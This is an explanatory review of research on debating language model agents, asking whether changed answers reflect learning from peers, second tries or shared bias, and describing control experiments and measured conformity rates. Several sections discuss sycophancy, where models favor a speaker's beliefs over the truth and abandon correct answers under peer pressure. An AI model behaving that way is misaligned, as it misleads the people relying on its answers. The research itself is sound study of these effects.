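# Do language model agents learn from one another or mostly from their own earlier outputs?

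## What would it mean for an agent to learn from a peer?

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. A language model agent is such a model answering or acting over several steps, with its earlier text, messages or stored notes in its input. Agents increasingly work in groups, where they debate questions, write to shared records and grade one another's output. An agent's peers are the other agents whose output it can read. They may be copies of the same model or different models.

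People who build groups of language model agents hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes, and they tend to trust an answer more when several agents give it. Both depend on the agents passing useful information to each other. If each agent mostly repeats what it has already written, the group costs more to run than a single agent and adds little. If agents pass on errors as readily as corrections, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

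### What can change while the weights stay fixed

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a peer's text can change only the model's input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the model draws its next token y from p(y | P, x; θ), where x is the question, P is the rest of the prompt, and θ is the weights. A peer's message is part of P. Picking up a task or a pattern from P while θ stays fixed is usually called in-context learning.

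"Learning" is less of a stretch here than it may sound. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analysed the standard building block of these models, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. It showed that running the block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different feed-forward weights. The context acts like an edit to the model that disappears once the text leaves the input. Some experimental models actually change their weights as they read. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested these "fast weights" on long documents, to see how much of the early pages the weights retain after those pages have left the input.

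Earlier outputs, whether an agent's own or a peer's, can reach an agent by three routes. The most common is the running transcript. The program that operates the agent sends the whole conversation with every new request, so anything written in step one is still in the input at step five. The second route is stored memory. The agent saves notes to a file or database, and the program inserts some of them into a later prompt, perhaps days later and perhaps for a different agent. In both cases the model's parameters θ stay the same, and the old text must be in the input to have any effect.

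The third route is later training, which does change θ. Developers can collect what agents wrote and train the next version of the model on it. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests doing this with the answers a debate produces. The peers' influence then no longer requires any text in the prompt, and it is much harder to trace, because training on the agent's own words and on its peers' words changes the same weights.

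### One debate, step by step

The same work by Du and colleagues set out the debate procedure that many later studies adapt. Several agents answer a question alone, read one another's answers, and revise over one or more rounds. Du and colleagues print a case with three agents, all copies of one model, and this sum:

3 + 7×9 + 19 − 21×18

The right answer is −293, since the multiplications come first (3 + 63 + 19 − 378).

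1. Each agent receives the question separately. The answers are 378, −351 and −357, all wrong. The first happens to be the value of 21×18 alone.
2. The program copies each agent's reply into the prompts of the other two and asks every agent for an updated answer.
3. The agents revise. They now answer −293, −293 and 19.
4. The program takes the most frequent answer, −293, as the answer of the group.

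The last step is majority voting, which doesn't require debate, since a program can just as well count the answers from step 1. Whether the exchange makes the result more accurate than that count is a separate question from whether the agents influence each other. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a variant in which some systems weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence. The code that Du and colleagues published counts votes equally, and if all three agents disagree, it returns the first answer in the list as the "most frequent" one.

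Three copies of one model can give three different answers to the same question because the model samples its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, and an early difference in wording can change the rest of the working. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) therefore treats each agent as a random function of the question. The first answers are independent only in the sense that the agents have not communicated, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Because copies of one model share all their weights, their errors can still coincide far more often than they would by chance.

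It therefore matters who is in the group. Choi and colleagues call a group of copies homogeneous and a mixed group heterogeneous. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) has a middle category for different models from one developer's family, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. A mixed-family group in that paper combines GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Models in a mixed group are less likely to have identical weaknesses, though models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same text.

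In step 2, the first agent's input for the second round contains the original question, then its own reply of 378, then a new message with its two peers' replies, then the request to update. The agent's own previous answer therefore influences its revision, separately from its peers' answers. In Choi and colleagues' notation, the set of answers that agent i sees in each round includes its own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives each agent its peers' previous responses, its own previous response and the question.

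An agent in a debate draws its next answer y from p(y | q, s, m), where q is the question, s is the agent's own earlier text and m is its peers' messages. The peers' contribution is the difference between this distribution and p(y | q, s), which omits their messages. The contribution of the agent's own earlier text is the difference between p(y | q, s, m) and p(y | q, m), which omits that text. A normal debate produces output only from p(y | q, s, m).

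### Four explanations for one changed answer

In the three-agent example, no agent had written −293 in the first round, so the two agents that reached it cannot have taken it from a peer's final answer. They may have used a peer's working or done the sum again. Usually, the interesting case is an agent that moves from its own answer A to an answer B that a peer has already given. The first version of Du and colleagues' paper includes an example in which two agents calculate 4 + 23×6 + 24 − 24×12. Agent 1 answers −244 in a single line. Agent 2 works out the two products, 138 and 288, and gets the correct total of −122. After the exchange, Agent 1 writes out the same steps and answers −122.

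The exchange looks like a pupil being corrected, and perhaps it is. If so, Agent 1 used Agent 2's argument, taking the order of operations from the text and working through the steps to reach the answer. If Agent 2 had made a mistake in the second product, an agent following the argument this way would have had some chance of noticing. People who recommend debate usually have this kind of "learning from a peer" in mind.

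Agent 1 may instead have copied the answer. Its prompt included the number −122 and a request to consider the other agents' opinions, so the model may in effect have settled on the number first and added working that played no part in choosing it. An agent that was copying would have taken −122 from a peer that showed no working, and would have taken −132 just as easily.

One reason to expect copying is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The term comes from research on how models treat users, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to a now popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, in which a sycophantic model favors responses that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts an echo of a user's false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, since otherwise the model may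 simply not know the answer. Sycophancy could plausibly extend from users to peers, because the published debate code gives each agent its peers' answers in a message marked as coming from the user. Conformity differs from this tendency in that it is an event, a change to a peer's answer after seeing it, and an agent can conform for good reasons. Social psychologists separate informational influence, where people treat what others say as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to fit in, and Hao and colleagues draw the parallel for agents.

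The third explanation is that Agent 1 might have changed its answer even without the peer. Its first reply contained no working, and any request to answer again could have led it to write some and find −122. Random sampling alone can also change an answer. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.3 each time someone asks. If someone asks twice, with nothing carried over, the first answer will be A and the second B in 18 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.3). If a peer happened to say B in between, the record will look like persuasion. In a real debate the two answers are not independent, because the agent's first answer is in its prompt and may make the agent more likely to repeat it or, if the wording invites doubt, less likely.

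Both agents may also lean towards B because similar training gave them the same bias. The true-or-false item "Bats are blind", from the benchmark that Batra and colleagues built, illustrates this better than a sum, where competent models can agree because they both get the right answer. The statement is false but commonly believed, and most models' training text will contain it. If an agent first answers "false", reads a peer's "true", and switches, the peer's message and the agent's second answer may both come from that text. This explanation overlaps with the third, since the agent might have switched without the message, but it also explains why the agent chose the peer's answer over any other, which the third does not. When the bias is shared, the peer's agreement is not a second piece of evidence, even if neither agent copied the other.

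More than one of the four can hold at once. An agent that already leans slightly towards B may need only a small push from a peer, and that push may come partly from the argument and partly from the bare number.

### Why reading the transcript does not settle it

The four explanations differ in what they predict the agent would have written under other inputs: with no peer message, with the answer but no working, with a bad argument for a wrong answer, or with a peer from another model family. A transcript shows the output for only one input, so it can't settle which explanation is right. Batra and colleagues note more generally that agreement after an exchange may reflect correction, copying, deference or persuasion. Even the simplest explanation, that the agent would have changed its answer anyway, takes another run to test. Researchers test it with a reflection control, in which the agent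 reconsiders the same number of times without seeing any peer's output.

An agent's own explanation, such as "I agree with the other agent's calculation", does not establish that it learned from the other agent. The explanation is more output from the same model, produced from the same input, and research on model reasoning has repeatedly found that the written steps do not always describe the computation that produced the answer. Qian distinguishes between the agent's label for how far it agrees, the agreement its reply expresses, and the change in its own answer. None of these alone establishes an underlying belief or the reasoning behind an answer.

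In the debates that Du and colleagues print, what an agent says about its peers can be a poor guide to whose answer it uses. In one, a concertgoer has overstated the size of an audience by 20 per cent and reported 48 people. Agent 1 correctly answers 40, and its peer answers 38.4. In the next round Agent 1 writes that the peer's answer is incorrect and proposes to use "the method in the first solution", but then computes 38.4, so its answer matches the peer's mistake even though its text rejects it. In another debate, about a chest of gems, Agent 2 starts with the correct total of 595 and receives a peer's wrong total of 225. It replies that after reviewing the other agents' solutions it agrees with "the second agent", who found 595. The second agent is Agent 2 itself, so it is repeating its own answer while appearing to defer to a peer.

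In one case from the same gem problem, Agent 1 begins with 40 rubies and a total of 225. After reading the peer's solution, it corrects the rubies to 140, matching the peer's count, but miscounts the emeralds and arrives at 560. It answers 595 only in the third round. Something evidently changed in round two, but counting only switches to the peer's answer would miss it.

### Log-odds: measuring a push that does not change the answer

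Counting switches has a related weakness, which is that it treats every unchanged answer as zero influence. A finer measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Batra and colleagues define an adoption margin for an agent whose previous answer was X and whose peer answered Y:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The margin m is the log-odds of the peer's answer Y against the agent's old answer X. The odds are the ratio of the two probabilities, p(Y)/p(X), and m is the natural logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when the peer's is more likely, and negative when the agent's is. The unit is the logit, and an increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

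Suppose an agent gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and a peer's answer 0.1, and after reading the peer's message it gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Its most likely answer is the same, but the odds of the peer's answer against its own have risen fourfold, from 1 to 8 to 1 to 2, or by about 1.4 logits. Now suppose a second agent goes from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.6. The odds have again risen fourfold, but this time the most likely answer changes. The peer influenced both agents equally, and the second changed its answer only because it started closer to even odds.

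Researchers need a model's token probabilities to compute the margin. These are always available when the model's weights are public, but commercial services often don't provide them, which is one reason so much of the detailed evidence comes from small open models.

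## How can a peer's influence be told apart from a second try?

Researchers can change several different parts of an agent's input when they run it again, and each choice rules out a different false conclusion.

### Asking again without peers

The reflection control keeps a researcher from crediting peers with changes the agent would have made alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) show how large that mistake can be. They ran teams of ten copies of a small open model on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers. One Qwen2.5-7B agent answering once got 25.6 per cent right, and a team that debated over three rounds got 58.8 per cent. But a team whose agents revised alone, using the same revision prompt without peer responses, got 61.0 per cent. The gain over a single attempt came from revising and voting, and debate added nothing.

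The control works only if the two runs differ in nothing but the peer's message. Batra and colleagues therefore give the control run the same debate message with only the other agents' responses removed. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) keeps the instruction to review a message but replaces the message with a neutral placeholder. Its agents, which included GPT-4o mini, lost more correct answers with the real message than with the placeholder, so the extra review step did not cause the additional losses.

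Researchers can also measure chance variation between runs directly. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays social deduction games with one player's speech reworded. Its model, deepseek-chat, can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random sampling. The study therefore also replays each game with no rewording, and counts only differences beyond those in the unchanged replay.

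### Replacing the message with filler

A peer's message makes the agent's input longer and puts more text between the question and the answer. Either effect could change the answer, whatever the message contains. A researcher can avoid mistaking these effects for persuasion by also testing the agent with filler of equal length in place of the message.

Qian replaced a peer's reply with filler, a neutral sentence repeated to roughly the same number of tokens, and asked the agent to rate its own earlier position from 1 to 7. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the real argument. Inkling's averages were 6.97 and 6.84. The argument's content therefore lowered Qwen's rating by 0.93 points and Inkling's by only 0.13.

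Bertalanič and Fortuna used real reasoning about unrelated problems as filler. Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3 per cent on GSM-Hard when its agents revised alone, 31.3 per cent with the unrelated reasoning in the prompt, and 20.7 per cent with their peers' actual reasoning. Without the filler condition, the whole drop of 27.6 points would have seemed to come from the peers' arguments, but irrelevant text was enough to cause 17 of those points. Such filler isn't perfectly neutral, though. Qwen2.5-7B did better with unrelated reasoning (63.2 per cent) than with none, and Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that the agents picked up useful arithmetic steps from it.

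In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a helper's message about a different question changed between 4 and 30 per cent of agents' answers, depending on the models and the question set. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) runs the agent from the same saved starting point with the real message, with the message hidden, and with an uninformative message in the same format. The difference between the real and uninformative messages is the effect of the content, while the difference between the uninformative message and none is the effect of receiving any message at all.

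### Deleting one message

By the third round of a debate, an agent's input holds several peers' messages and its own earlier replies. A researcher can isolate the effect of one message by deleting it and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) either remove a message or shuffle its tokens. Shuffling destroys the argument but keeps the length and vocabulary, so the shuffled message also serves as filler. With Qwen3-4B, 5.7 per cent of messages corrected the receiving agent's answer and 1.2 per cent introduced an error.

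Researchers can also separate copying an answer from following an argument by deleting part of the peer's message. Batra and colleagues remove either the line with the final answer or everything else, and measure how far each version moves the adoption margin compared with no peer text. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B on medical questions from the MedQA benchmark. When the model saw the peer's reasoning as well as its answer, instead of the answer alone, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose by 41 percentage points and the share of right answers it kept fell by 38.

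Deleting a peer's message can also fail to reveal its influence. If two peers make the same point, removing one message may have no effect even though removing both would, as Chidichimo (2026) shows in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*. A peer's message may also have shaped the agent's own reply in an earlier round. That reply stays in the transcript after the deletion, so some of the peer's influence remains.

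### Matching the computing budget

Three agents debating over three rounds write nine answers. If they beat one agent that writes a single answer, the conversation may have helped, or nine attempts may be better than one. An equal-budget control gives the same amount of computing to agents that do not communicate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used this control with 23 small open models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question sets that left room for improvement, but it did no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers.

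Whether two budgets are equal depends on what is counted. In that comparison, the two sides generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because agents reread one another's answers in every round. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts everything the agents generate, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another, and enforces a limit on each task. It points out that an earlier study matched only the maximum number of iterations and the average reasoning tokens, and that the group in that study averaged 27.7 turns while the single agent averaged 7.2. Token use is even harder to measure in commercial models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found reported token counts so unreliable that it matched the requested budgets instead, though actual use might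 differ. The same problem arises when agents read one another's past work, since reading also uses up budget.

### Three parallel runs from one first answer

Hao and colleagues applied the reflection control to every agent in a large debate experiment. Five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. They disagreed on 1,048, but eight of these have no second-round records. The remaining 1,040 questions, each answered by five agents, give 5,200 agent-question pairs.

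Each agent then answered again in three separate calls. In the reflection condition, it saw the question, the options and its own previous answer. In the second condition it also saw its four peers' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider. Because the calls ran in parallel from the same first answer, none could affect the others.

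| Condition | Pairs that changed answer | Accuracy of individual agents on disputed questions | Accuracy of majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

In 1,923 of 5,200 pairs, or 37 per cent, the agent changed its answer under reflection, without seeing any peer's answer. Hao and colleagues set these pairs aside because the agent might have changed its answer anyway, which left 3,277 stable pairs. In 960 of these, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw the peers' answers without reasoning, which gives a conformity rate of 29.3 per cent. In another 487, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers, but adopted one of them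 when it also saw the reasoning. The agent changed its answer in some other way in 143 pairs and never changed it in the remaining 1,687.

The 960 is probably too high as a count of changes that peers caused. Of the 2,436 pairs that changed when the agent saw its peers' answers, 1,342 had also changed under reflection and 1,094 had not. Another 581 pairs changed under reflection but not when the agent saw its peers' answers. In some of those, a peer's support may have led the agent to keep its answer, but others are likely to be chance differences between runs. Chance can also produce a change only in the run with peers, so some of the 960 must be second tries. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that one reflection call is a limited test of stability, though they mention the opposite risk, that it misses real adoption. Several reflection runs for each pair would give a better estimate.

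### Harmful and beneficial adoption

Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so peers did slightly more good than harm. The 1,923 changes under reflection had a better ratio of good to harm, with 727 corrections and 452 new errors. Among the 487 agents that were swayed only by reasoning, harm was slightly more common, with 166 going from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right.

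The raw counts are a poor measure of how well agents choose between good and bad advice, because agents had fewer chances to adopt a right answer than a wrong one. All 1,466 stable agents that began with the right answer had at least one peer with a wrong one, and 295 of them (20 per cent) adopted it. Of the 1,811 that began with a wrong answer, 891 had no peer with the right one and so could not adopt it from a peer. Of the other 920, 349 (38 per cent) did.

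That comparison is still uneven, because agents with the right answer usually had more peers who agreed with them. Three of the four peers agreed with the agent in 52 per cent of the cases that began right, but in only 29 per cent of the cases that began wrong with a correct peer available. Agents with that much support seldom change their answers. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated both rates separately for agents with zero, one, two or three supporters, then averaged them using the same weights for both groups. After this adjustment, beneficial adoption was 33.1 per cent and harmful adoption 24.4 per cent, a gap of 8.75 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 13.4). When agents also saw reasoning, the rates were 40.4 and 32.1 per cent.

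An agent that only counted how many peers gave each answer would have adopted right and wrong answers about equally often when its own answer had the same level of support. The gap suggests that GPT-4o also drew on something else, perhaps partial knowledge of the answer. The adjustment equalises how many peers supported the agent but not how united the others were. It also hides a reversal among agents with no supporters. Those with the right answer adopted a wrong one in 68.4 per cent of cases, while those with a wrong answer adopted the right one in 60.1 per cent. When agents could also see their peers' reasoning, the figures were 95.9 and 75.8 per cent. The prompts may have contributed to agents almost always giving up a right answer that no peer shared, because they included the peers' reasoning but only the final answer from the agent's own first attempt.

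### Changing how many peers are right

In an ordinary debate, the number of correct peers depends on how hard the question is. To separate the two, Hao and colleagues chose 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had answered wrongly at first and still got wrong after reflection, and used the answer key to write its peers' answers. The agent saw four answers and no reasoning. It ended up right 5.6 per cent of the time when none of the four was correct, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were.

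A single correct peer facing a wrong majority of three therefore helped very little. The largest increase, 47.2 points, came when the correct answer had as much support as the wrong one. With a two-against-two split there was no majority to follow, yet the agent chose correctly more often than not, which again suggests some ability to recognise the right answer. This ability had few chances to help in the natural debates, where only 205 of the 1,811 stable agents that began wrong, or 11 per cent, faced a majority of correct peers.

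Another experiment kept a single peer's wrong answer fixed and varied what the peer wrote to support it. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o looked susceptible, told the agent that it had previously given the correct answer, and showed it the peer's message. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4 per cent of cases when the peer merely stated it and 64.8 per cent when the peer insisted that it was correct. The rate was 78.2 per cent when the peer added generic text that made no real argument, and 87.0 per cent when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question.

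The generic text is close to a filler control, and its effect depended on the model. Compared with bare insistence, it raised adoption by 13.4 points in GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and made no clear difference in Qwen3-Plus. The specific false argument led to more adoption than the generic text in all three models, but it was also about 100 tokens longer. GPT-4o's high rates may also overstate the peer's influence, because in 193 of the 500 cases the peer offered the same wrong answer that GPT-4o had actually given in the first round, so the model may have been repeating its own earlier answer.

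### The effect on the group's answer

Individual agents became more accurate with each addition to the prompt, but the majority vote did not. It was right on 77.35 per cent of the 4,900 questions after reflection and on the same share after agents read their peers' answers and reasoning, although this full exchange used 57 per cent more tokens. The vote went from wrong to right on 107 questions between these two conditions and from right to wrong on another 107. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so the results are consistent with at most a small effect in either direction.

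A small change in overall accuracy can hide corrections and new errors that mostly cancel out. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gives an example in which three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions and the accuracy of their majority answer fell from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent. The debate overturned six correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones.

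Hao and colleagues tested whether warning agents against conformity helps. They predicted which agents would adopt a peer's answer and told the most likely fifth to change their answers only for a concrete reason. Harmful adoption in that group fell by 1.4 points, but beneficial adoption fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. The same warning raised accuracy by 14.6 points among high-risk agents that had started with the right answer and kept it under reflection, but selecting those agents required the answer key, which is not available in practice.

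### How far the numbers travel

Models vary widely in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. On the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 12 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 37 per cent and Qwen3-Plus 74 per cent. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often (48 per cent) when it could see its peers' answers, so subtracting the rate without peers from the rate with them would give a negative figure for peer influence. Among the changes that conformed to peers' answers, corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that Hao and colleagues tried, but only the main GPT-4o result is precise enough to rule out an even split.

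How often an agent changes its answer depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model. In a separate test of 14,055 cases where GPT-4o had started right, Hao and colleagues gave it three peers who backed one wrong answer and one who backed the right one. GPT-4o joined the wrong majority 4 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, correct agents with one supporter adopted a wrong answer in 41.6 per cent of cases, but that experiment included only questions on which the model's five copies had already disagreed, where it was presumably least sure. Qian's committees of newer models debated opinion questions on which they often agreed from the start, and changed their chosen option in only 4 to 5 per cent of turns.

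It is also unclear whether reflection does as well as debate in models that reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues tested eleven configurations of such models, and private revision ended with fewer correct answers than debate when both started from the same first answers. Hao and colleagues found a tie between reflection and debate, but they tested only one round of exchange among copies of one model on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold in other settings.

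The size of the reflection effect depends on the wording of the prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider. A researcher who compares a neutral reflection prompt with a debate prompt that invites doubt would therefore overstate the influence of peers. When GPT-4o answered the same questions three times without seeing any earlier answer, its answers differed in 22.4 per cent of comparisons. Both rates of change were lower than this, which suggests that seeing its previous answer made GPT-4o more likely to repeat it.

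## How strongly do an agent's own earlier outputs shape its later ones?

Language models learn from books, web pages and conversations, in which an author who defends an answer in one paragraph seldom drops it in the next, and a page with several mistakes is likely to contain more. A model trained to predict such text will tend to continue in the same way when its input includes its own earlier output. Sometimes that is sensible, since an agent that has worked out a sum correctly has good reason to repeat the result.

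Developers also train models on conversations in which labels mark each message as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system's operator. An agent could therefore keep its earlier answer because of the answer's content, regardless of who wrote it, or because the label marks the answer as its own.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured the combined effect with a two-turn design. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and got about three quarters of these questions right. A second prompt then offered advice supposedly from another language model, gave that model's accuracy (between 50 and 100 per cent) and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented this adviser so that they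 could vary its advice freely. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half the runs Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible, averaged over three kinds of advice (opposing, agreeing and blank). This tendency to keep an earlier answer more often when it is visible is called choice-supportive bias. When the advice opposed the first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0 per cent of cases with the answer hidden and 39.2 per cent with it visible. When the advice agreed or was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. The averages imply that it changed a hidden answer about 12 per cent of the time when the advice was blank, which is roughly how often it gives a different answer on a second try.

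The researchers also calculated Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though Gemma had just produced everything in it.

Gemma evidently still used the question when an earlier answer was visible, rather than just copying the letter. When Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the visible answer with the wrong one, Gemma abandoned 74.5 per cent of these planted answers but only 8.8 per cent of its own. The bias was about as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, where Gemma changed 17.2 per cent of visible answers and 33.2 per cent of hidden ones. This suggests that the bias doesn't come from favouring anything in the prompt over facts stored in the model's weights. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning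 model, also showed the bias.

### Why the same model gives way too easily

An agent that clings to its answers should be hard to persuade, but Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. An ideal reasoner would combine its own confidence with the adviser's accuracy. If it gives its own answer a probability of c, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option, its new confidence in its own answer should be

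c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this comes to about 0.63, so the reasoner should become less sure but keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, that would take it from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch. When its answer was visible, the drop was 2.0 times the ideal amount, not counting the boost from seeing the answer. That would take its confidence to 0.46, but the boost of 0.21 would bring it back to 0.67, and Gemma would keep its answer.

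The example applies averages to a single case, but the measured totals follow the same pattern. Under opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low when the model couldn't see that answer and 0.09 too high when it could. Gemma can therefore favor its first answer and still overreact to disagreement, because seeing the answer adds confidence while disagreement removes too much of it. The two errors partly cancel when both are present.

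Gemma could overreact to opposing advice even when the adviser was only guessing. In one condition the adviser was 50 per cent accurate on questions with two options, and the prompt included a reminder that this was chance. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Supporting advice did not cause the same overreaction. It raised Gemma's confidence by only 1.1 times the ideal amount, so Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy alone explains the results.

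In a normal debate, where an agent can see its own last answer, it can both favor that answer too much and overreact to disagreement. These errors can offset each other, so a moderate rate of switching is poor evidence that the agent has weighed its peers' answers well. Hiding the agent's earlier answer to make it more open-minded could easily backfire, because nothing would then offset the overreaction to disagreement.

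### The author or the argument

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma's final answer differed from the first in 33.2 per cent of cases when the first was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than a pull towards any answer in the prompt.

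A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, with its built-in reasoning mode off, on 100 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. The model first wrote a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. Ni then replayed that text in a new prompt, either as the model's own previous turn or as "another participant's worked solution", and added a note in which another participant named an option, with or without an argument. The table shows the share of right first answers that became wrong after a wrong note, and the share of wrong first answers that became right after a correct one.

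| Text before the note | Right answers lost: no note / bare note / note with false argument | Wrong answers corrected: no note / bare note / note with true explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% / 27.6% / 40.2% | 21.4% / 80.2% / 95.0% |
| Reasoning and answer, as the model's own turn | 2.1% / 1.9% / 20.5% | 8.5% / 23.3% / 71.4% |
| The same text, quoted from another participant | 0.0% / 1.0% / 16.1% | 15.7% / 44.8% / 80.0% |
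| Answer only, as the model's own turn | 3.7% / 8.4% / 30.9% | 29.6% / 43.9% / 89.7% |

The bare wrong note raised the error rate by about 22 points when nothing came before it, but had almost no effect after the replay. On matched questions, the replay reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points when the text appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 when it appeared as someone else's. It reduced the effect of a false argument by 16.3 and 15.8 points, respectively. Neither filler of similar length nor a worked solution for a different wrong option gave detectable protection, so the text apparently has to support the right answer. The size of the protection is less certain than its direction, because an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed the official answers to some of the questions. On the 79 that passed, the protection against a bare note fell to 14.6 points for the model's own text and 15.4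 for quoted text.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Gemma was shown a single letter, whereas Qwen was shown several sentences of reasoning. Who gave the earlier answer may matter more when only a letter is shown, because a model can check and reuse reasoning whoever wrote it, but a letter shows only that someone chose it. Ni's shortest replays are weak evidence for this. A bare answer in the model's own voice removed 17.5 points of the bare note's effect, while a quoted one removed only 9.4. But about a fifth of the outputs after quoted answers hit the length limit before finishing, which is enough to reverse that comparison.

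Ni's results do not rule out some effect of authorship even for full reasoning, since the data are compatible with a difference of about five points between the model's own text and quoted text. The prompt with the quoted solution also ended by asking whether the model wanted to keep or change "your answer", which might have led the model to treat the quoted solution as its own.

Whether earlier text is labelled as the model's own or as a quotation may matter more when the earlier answer is wrong. A bare correct note fixed 80.2 per cent of wrong answers without a replay, 44.8 per cent when the model's wrong reasoning was replayed as a quotation, and 23.3 per cent when the same reasoning was replayed as its own. Part of each fall would have happened without any note, because the replays also made the model less likely to correct itself unprompted. After subtracting unprompted corrections,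 the note fixed about 29 per cent of answers after the quoted text and 15 per cent after the model's own text. The estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference, but a model that finds faults more easily in text labelled as someone else's would produce this pattern.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for that pattern by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the mistake was "The answer is 3". The model corrected the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the mistake, it ended its turn without adding anything.

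The size of the blind spot is one minus the ratio of the two success rates:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | mistake in own reply) / P(correct | mistake in user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when the same mistakes appear in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of mistakes in the user's message and 20 per cent in its own reply has a blind spot of 75 per cent. Tsui measured an average of 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the mistakes are identical in both cases.

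Adding the word "Wait" to the end of the faulty reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in non-reasoning mode rose from 11.7 to 86.8 per cent. The word works without adding new information because, in models' training text, it often comes just before someone reconsiders.

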